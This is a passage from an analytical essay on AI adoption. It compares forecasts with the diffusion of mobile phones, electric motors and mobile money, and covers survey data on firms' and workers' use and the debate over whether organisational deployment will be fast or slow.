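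The World Bank's forecast depends on governments quickly closing gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. These are largely the gaps that Microsoft describes, so the two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Governments had to do much less for the mobile boom. After Nigeria licensed private operators, millions of people had phones within four years, even though schools had not improved and electricity was still unreliable. Closing the gaps that hold back AI will probably take much longer, as the slow growth of mobile internet suggests.

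For people who are already online, AI is free, several companies compete to supply it, and it improves every few months. Forecasts of their use could easily be too low, especially in Asian countries where models have only recently become good at the local language. For most Africans, who are offline, a low forecast is more likely to be right, at least for the next few years.

AI would come closest to leapfrogging if people could use it without the internet. The World Bank recommends voice services on basic phones for people who can't read or can't afford a smartphone. Perhaps half of Africans own some kind of phone, nearly twice as many as use mobile internet on their own device, so such services could reach far more people than chatbot apps do. Someone would have to pay for the calls, though, and services for poor farmers are unlikely to attract many advertisers.

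## From personal use to deployment in organisations

A trader in Lagos who bought a phone in 2003 could ring a supplier the same afternoon. Before an AI tool saves a company any money, the company usually has to connect it to its records, decide who checks the output and who answers for mistakes, and often rearrange several people's jobs. Nearly all the mobile forecasts were about how many people would buy a phone, so they are a poor guide to how organisations will adopt AI. The spread of electric motors through factories is a closer comparison, and so is mobile money, which needed shops, banks and regulators as well as phones.

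### How many firms use AI

The best American figures on businesses' use of AI come from a government survey of a representative sample of firms, conducted every two weeks. From mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17 and 20 per cent of businesses used AI, and between 20 and 23 per cent expected to within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The news site TechInformed put the share using AI at just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026.

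These figures are not directly comparable with the older ones. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI used in producing goods or services, and it now asks about any business function. Under the old question about 9 per cent of firms used AI in mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), so much of the apparent doubling since then comes from the change in wording. Adoption was still growing fast before the change, by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

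Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, surveys firms with at least ten employees. The share using AI rose only from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 8.1 per cent in 2023, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). It then rose to 13.5 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. The 48 per cent growth in the last year was a little faster than the average annual growth in African mobile connections from 2003 to 2010. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the share ranges from 42 per cent in Denmark to 5.2 per cent in Romania.

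These shares look low beside the 40.5 per cent of American workers who use generative AI for their job. Part of the gap comes from the method of counting, as it did with SIM cards. In a survey of firms, a plumber with two employees counts as much as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) also weights firms by number of employees, which raises the American share from 18 to 32 per cent. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to people who use a chatbot at work although their employer has not adopted AI.

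| What is counted | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms | Second quarter of 2026 | Just over 21 per cent |
| US firms, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32 per cent |
| US workers, for their job | August 2026 | 40.5 per cent |
| EU firms with at least 10 employees | 2025 | 20 per cent |
| Danish firms with at least 10 employees | 2025 | 42 per cent |

American firms also forecast their own use of AI, and they have not repeated the mobile operators' mistake. In the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months. It grew by 14 per cent, so actual use was about 0.9 times the forecast. In late 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were. But these forecasts were easier to make, because they covered only six months and firms know their own plans.

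### Why deployment may take decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known case that deployment will be slow. They expect AI to change the economy as electricity and the internet did, but over decades. They divide the process into stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and professions adapt. Better models speed up the first stage much more than the last, which often requires many people to agree. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

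In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that "deployment is not diffusion". By deployment they mean releasing a feature to users, which takes a day, not building AI into a firm's work. For nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

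The first example is evidence of both slow and rapid uptake. Use of ChatGPT's thinking models had stayed low for a year, but it jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in its first two months but had apparently only doubled to 200 million a year later. It has since passed 1.2 billion, so that part of their argument now looks weak.

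Their point about depth of use has held up better. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cites an early estimate that generative AI assisted 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of American working hours. Assuming that AI makes an assisted hour a quarter more productive, he concludes that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. The latest estimate is 5.3 per cent of hours, which on the same assumption gives a gain of about 1.3 per cent. That is well above the early range but still small for a tool that two-fifths of workers use.

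Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories, whose standard history is a 1990 article by the economist Paul David. Generating stations opened in New York and London in 1881. According to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and did not supply half until the 1920s.

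In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts and belts on several floors, all at the same speed. According to History News Network, this governed the flow of work through the building. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, so little changed. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor, because owners could then build light, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order the work required. According to David, this took time because scrapping a steam plant that still worked didn't pay, and few architects and engineers knew how to design the new kind of factory.

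Homes were also slow to adopt electricity, which weakens the comparison. Only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light around 1900, and they also took until the 1920s to reach half. A family didn't have to reorganise anything to use a light bulb, so a good part of the delay must have come from building the electricity network and bringing down the price. AI arrived over a network that already existed, and most American adults were using it within three years.

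David's first reason does apply to firms adopting AI. Their equivalent of the working steam plant is their old software, their contracts and their division of work between departments. These cost less to replace than a building, but more people can object to replacing them.

### Why it may go faster this time

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which would require firms to deploy it very quickly. Scott Alexander, a writer who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, published a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The investment firm Sequoia Capital has a milder view. It expects human-level AI to arrive later than enthusiasts had hoped, but sees no delay in adoption, because start-ups selling AI products are reaching $100 million in revenue faster than any before them. Sequoia invests in such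 companies, so it has a financial interest in this view.

People who expect organisations to adopt AI quickly argue that a firm can buy it over the internet in an afternoon, with nothing to build. They add that the price of a given level of ability falls by a large factor each year, so a project that loses money today may be profitable next year without any change in the plan. A new company can also organise itself around AI from the start, as the owner of a new factory could around electric motors, and take customers from firms that don't adapt.

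Agents are the most important part of the move from personal use to deployment in organisations. A chatbot speeds up one step and leaves a person to fit the result into everything around it, much as factories first used electric motors to turn their old shafts. An agent that handles an invoice from arrival to payment replaces the steps together, so the firm has less to rearrange. Agents could also do some of the work of introducing AI, since much of it is reading old code, connecting databases and writing instructions, and AI is good at all of these.

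The strongest form of the argument is that AI will soon improve itself until no organisational obstacle can hold it back. Alexander treats self-improvement as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design can't remove the obstacles because they lie outside the AI system, in regulation, safety testing and the need for people to agree. They concede that if AI learns to improve itself, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong.

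Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) restated this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when agents had become much more capable. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but still think that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. They see a growing gap between agents' performance on tasks where success is easy to check, which has improved fast, and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Most office work probably lies between these two kinds of task.

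The evidence on whether AI can install itself is also mixed. OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work. A product that installed itself wouldn't need them, although companies often send engineers out with a new product and stop once it matures.

Two older forecasts support the view that AI will spread slowly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did then, according to the magazine Prospect. Hinton has withdrawn the forecast. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that his predictions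 about the technology were eerily accurate but those about society mostly were not, and Kokotajlo has conceded the point about society. The forecasters AI Digest surveyed about 2025 also predicted models' abilities well and revenue poorly, but their revenue forecasts were too low rather than too high.

### What happened in Danish workplaces

In the most careful study of AI inside organisations, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in eleven occupations that chatbots are expected to affect early, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 answered each time. Denmark's statistics office sent the invitations, so the researchers could link each answer to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

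By late 2024, 43 per cent of employers encouraged the use of chatbots and only about 6 per cent prohibited it. Employers' actions greatly affected how much people used chatbots.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work | Workers who used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Encouraged use | 76 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and trained staff | 93 per cent | 28 per cent |

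Some of this difference may come from firms encouraging chatbots where staff already liked them. But Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers of similar age and experience in the same occupation, and found that a firm's age, size and productivity explained almost none of the variation in whether it encouraged use. Surveys of firms and of workers disagree because two in five people had used a chatbot with no help from their employer (first row).

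Chatbots also created work. About 17 per cent of users in workplaces with some initiative had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure it met the rules, and another quarter involved fitting AI into how the workplace ran. Teachers who had never used a chatbot were spending time detecting homework written by one.

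Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings changed after ChatGPT's release for users and non-users, and for workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after the release. This held even for daily users and people who reported large time savings. Most users (85 per cent) said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

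They did find that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but too few people switched to affect the average.

Humlum and Vestergaard interpret their result as the early, costly phase of a major technology, as with electric motors, and Denmark's flexible labour market makes slow hiring and firing an unlikely explanation. But comparing adopters with non-adopters can't detect an effect that is the same for both, such as a fall in pay across a whole occupation. The newest survey and records also date from late 2024, before agents were in wide use, so the study covers chatbots in old workflows and can't test the strongest version of the fast case.

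### Time saved and the queue for testing

Newer data are available for scientists, who are heavy users of AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined 15 million conversations with Gemini, a list of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of those surveyed used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, roughly 15 per cent of a 45-hour week, and they put most of that time into more research.

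Nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu. Scientists also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output, which offset part of their productivity gains (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). AI helped less with laboratory work (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 2026). Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as physical experiments and checking.

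Suppose a project takes twelve months, with four spent on reading, coding and writing and eight on experiments. If AI halves the time spent on reading, coding and writing, the project takes ten months. If AI makes that work instant, the project still takes eight months, and only faster experiments can shorten it further.

The figures are the scientists' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Google also sells the AI, so the seven hours should be treated with caution, but this concern doesn't apply to the backlog, which doesn't make the product look good. A longer backlog can also help a laboratory, because having more ideas than it can test lets it pick better ones. But it does mean that the hours individuals save overstate what the organisation gains, which fits the Danish result.

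### Mobile money

M-Pesa, a mobile phone service that Safaricom launched in Kenya in March 2007, depended on institutions as much as on customers. A customer hands cash to a shopkeeper who acts as an agent, and the agent credits the customer's phone. The customer then sends the money by text message to someone who collects cash from another agent. M-Pesa had about 2 million customers after a year, a fifth of Safaricom's subscribers, and it had more than 9 million after three years.

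Safaricom could do this because most Kenyan mobile users were already its customers, it had built a dense network of agents, and the central bank let a telephone company run the service before the country had detailed rules for it. Similar services did much worse where any of these conditions was missing.

Vodacom launched M-Pesa in Tanzania in April 2008 and had about 280,000 customers after fourteen months, compared with 2.7 million for the Kenyan service over the same period after its launch. The Tanzanian service had about a third as many agents and a smaller share of the market. In South Africa, Vodacom launched M-Pesa in 2010 with a bank as its partner and aimed for 10 million customers within three years. It closed the service in 2016 with about 1 million registered customers, of whom some 76,000 were active. The actual-to-forecast ratio was at most 0.1, whereas Vodacom had once underestimated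 its own phone business 39-fold. Most South Africans could already get a bank account, and identity checks made signing up slow. Vodacom had probably assumed that Kenya's uptake was typical.

Phones spread through Nigeria as fast as anywhere in Africa once the government licensed private operators, but mobile money spread slowly. The central bank decided in 2009 that telephone companies could not lead a mobile money service, and relaxed this rule only in 2018. According to the World Bank's Global Findex survey, 6 per cent of Nigerian adults had a mobile money account in 2017, compared with 73 per cent in Kenya and 39 per cent in Tanzania.

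Countries that took up phones at similar speeds differed more than tenfold in their use of mobile money. Use in Tanzania started slowly but did not stay low. For AI, this suggests that deployment will be uneven, fast where a firm can decide for itself, as in software or marketing, and slow where a regulator or a profession has to agree, as in medicine. Mobile money is an imperfect parallel, because its users were mostly individuals sending money to relatives. Kenyan businesses began using it later, and Safaricom didn't open a dedicated payment service for shops until 2013.

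### Where the two sides part

Both sides now agree that AI will keep improving and will eventually change most organisations. Even *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that use in safety-critical fields will be slow, and objects mainly that they understate how far the change will go. The two sides still disagree about whether better AI can shorten the last stage, and several measurements bear on this question.

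| Point in dispute | Would favour fast deployment | Would favour slow deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Does wide use become deep use? | The share of working hours assisted by AI rises well above 5 or 6 per cent | More people use AI, but the share of hours stays flat |
| Do adopting firms pull ahead? | Pay, hours or hiring at adopting workplaces diverge from the rest | Differences stay within about 2 per cent in data from 2025 onwards |
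| Does checking shrink as models improve? | Scientists clear their backlogs and verify less | Checking grows along with output |
| Can new firms bypass old ones? | Young firms with few staff take large market shares | Established firms keep their customers while they adapt |
| Can agents work where mistakes are costly? | Hospitals and banks hand whole tasks to agents within a year or two of release | Such firms keep AI to drafting, transcription and second opinions |

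According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan would also significantly revise this view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Agents can now do long software jobs with little help, which comes close to this in one field, but software is also where success is easiest to check. The Danish question may be the quickest to settle. Denmark continuously updates its records of pay and hours, so a new round of the survey could show within months whether workplaces that use agents have begun to differ from the rest.
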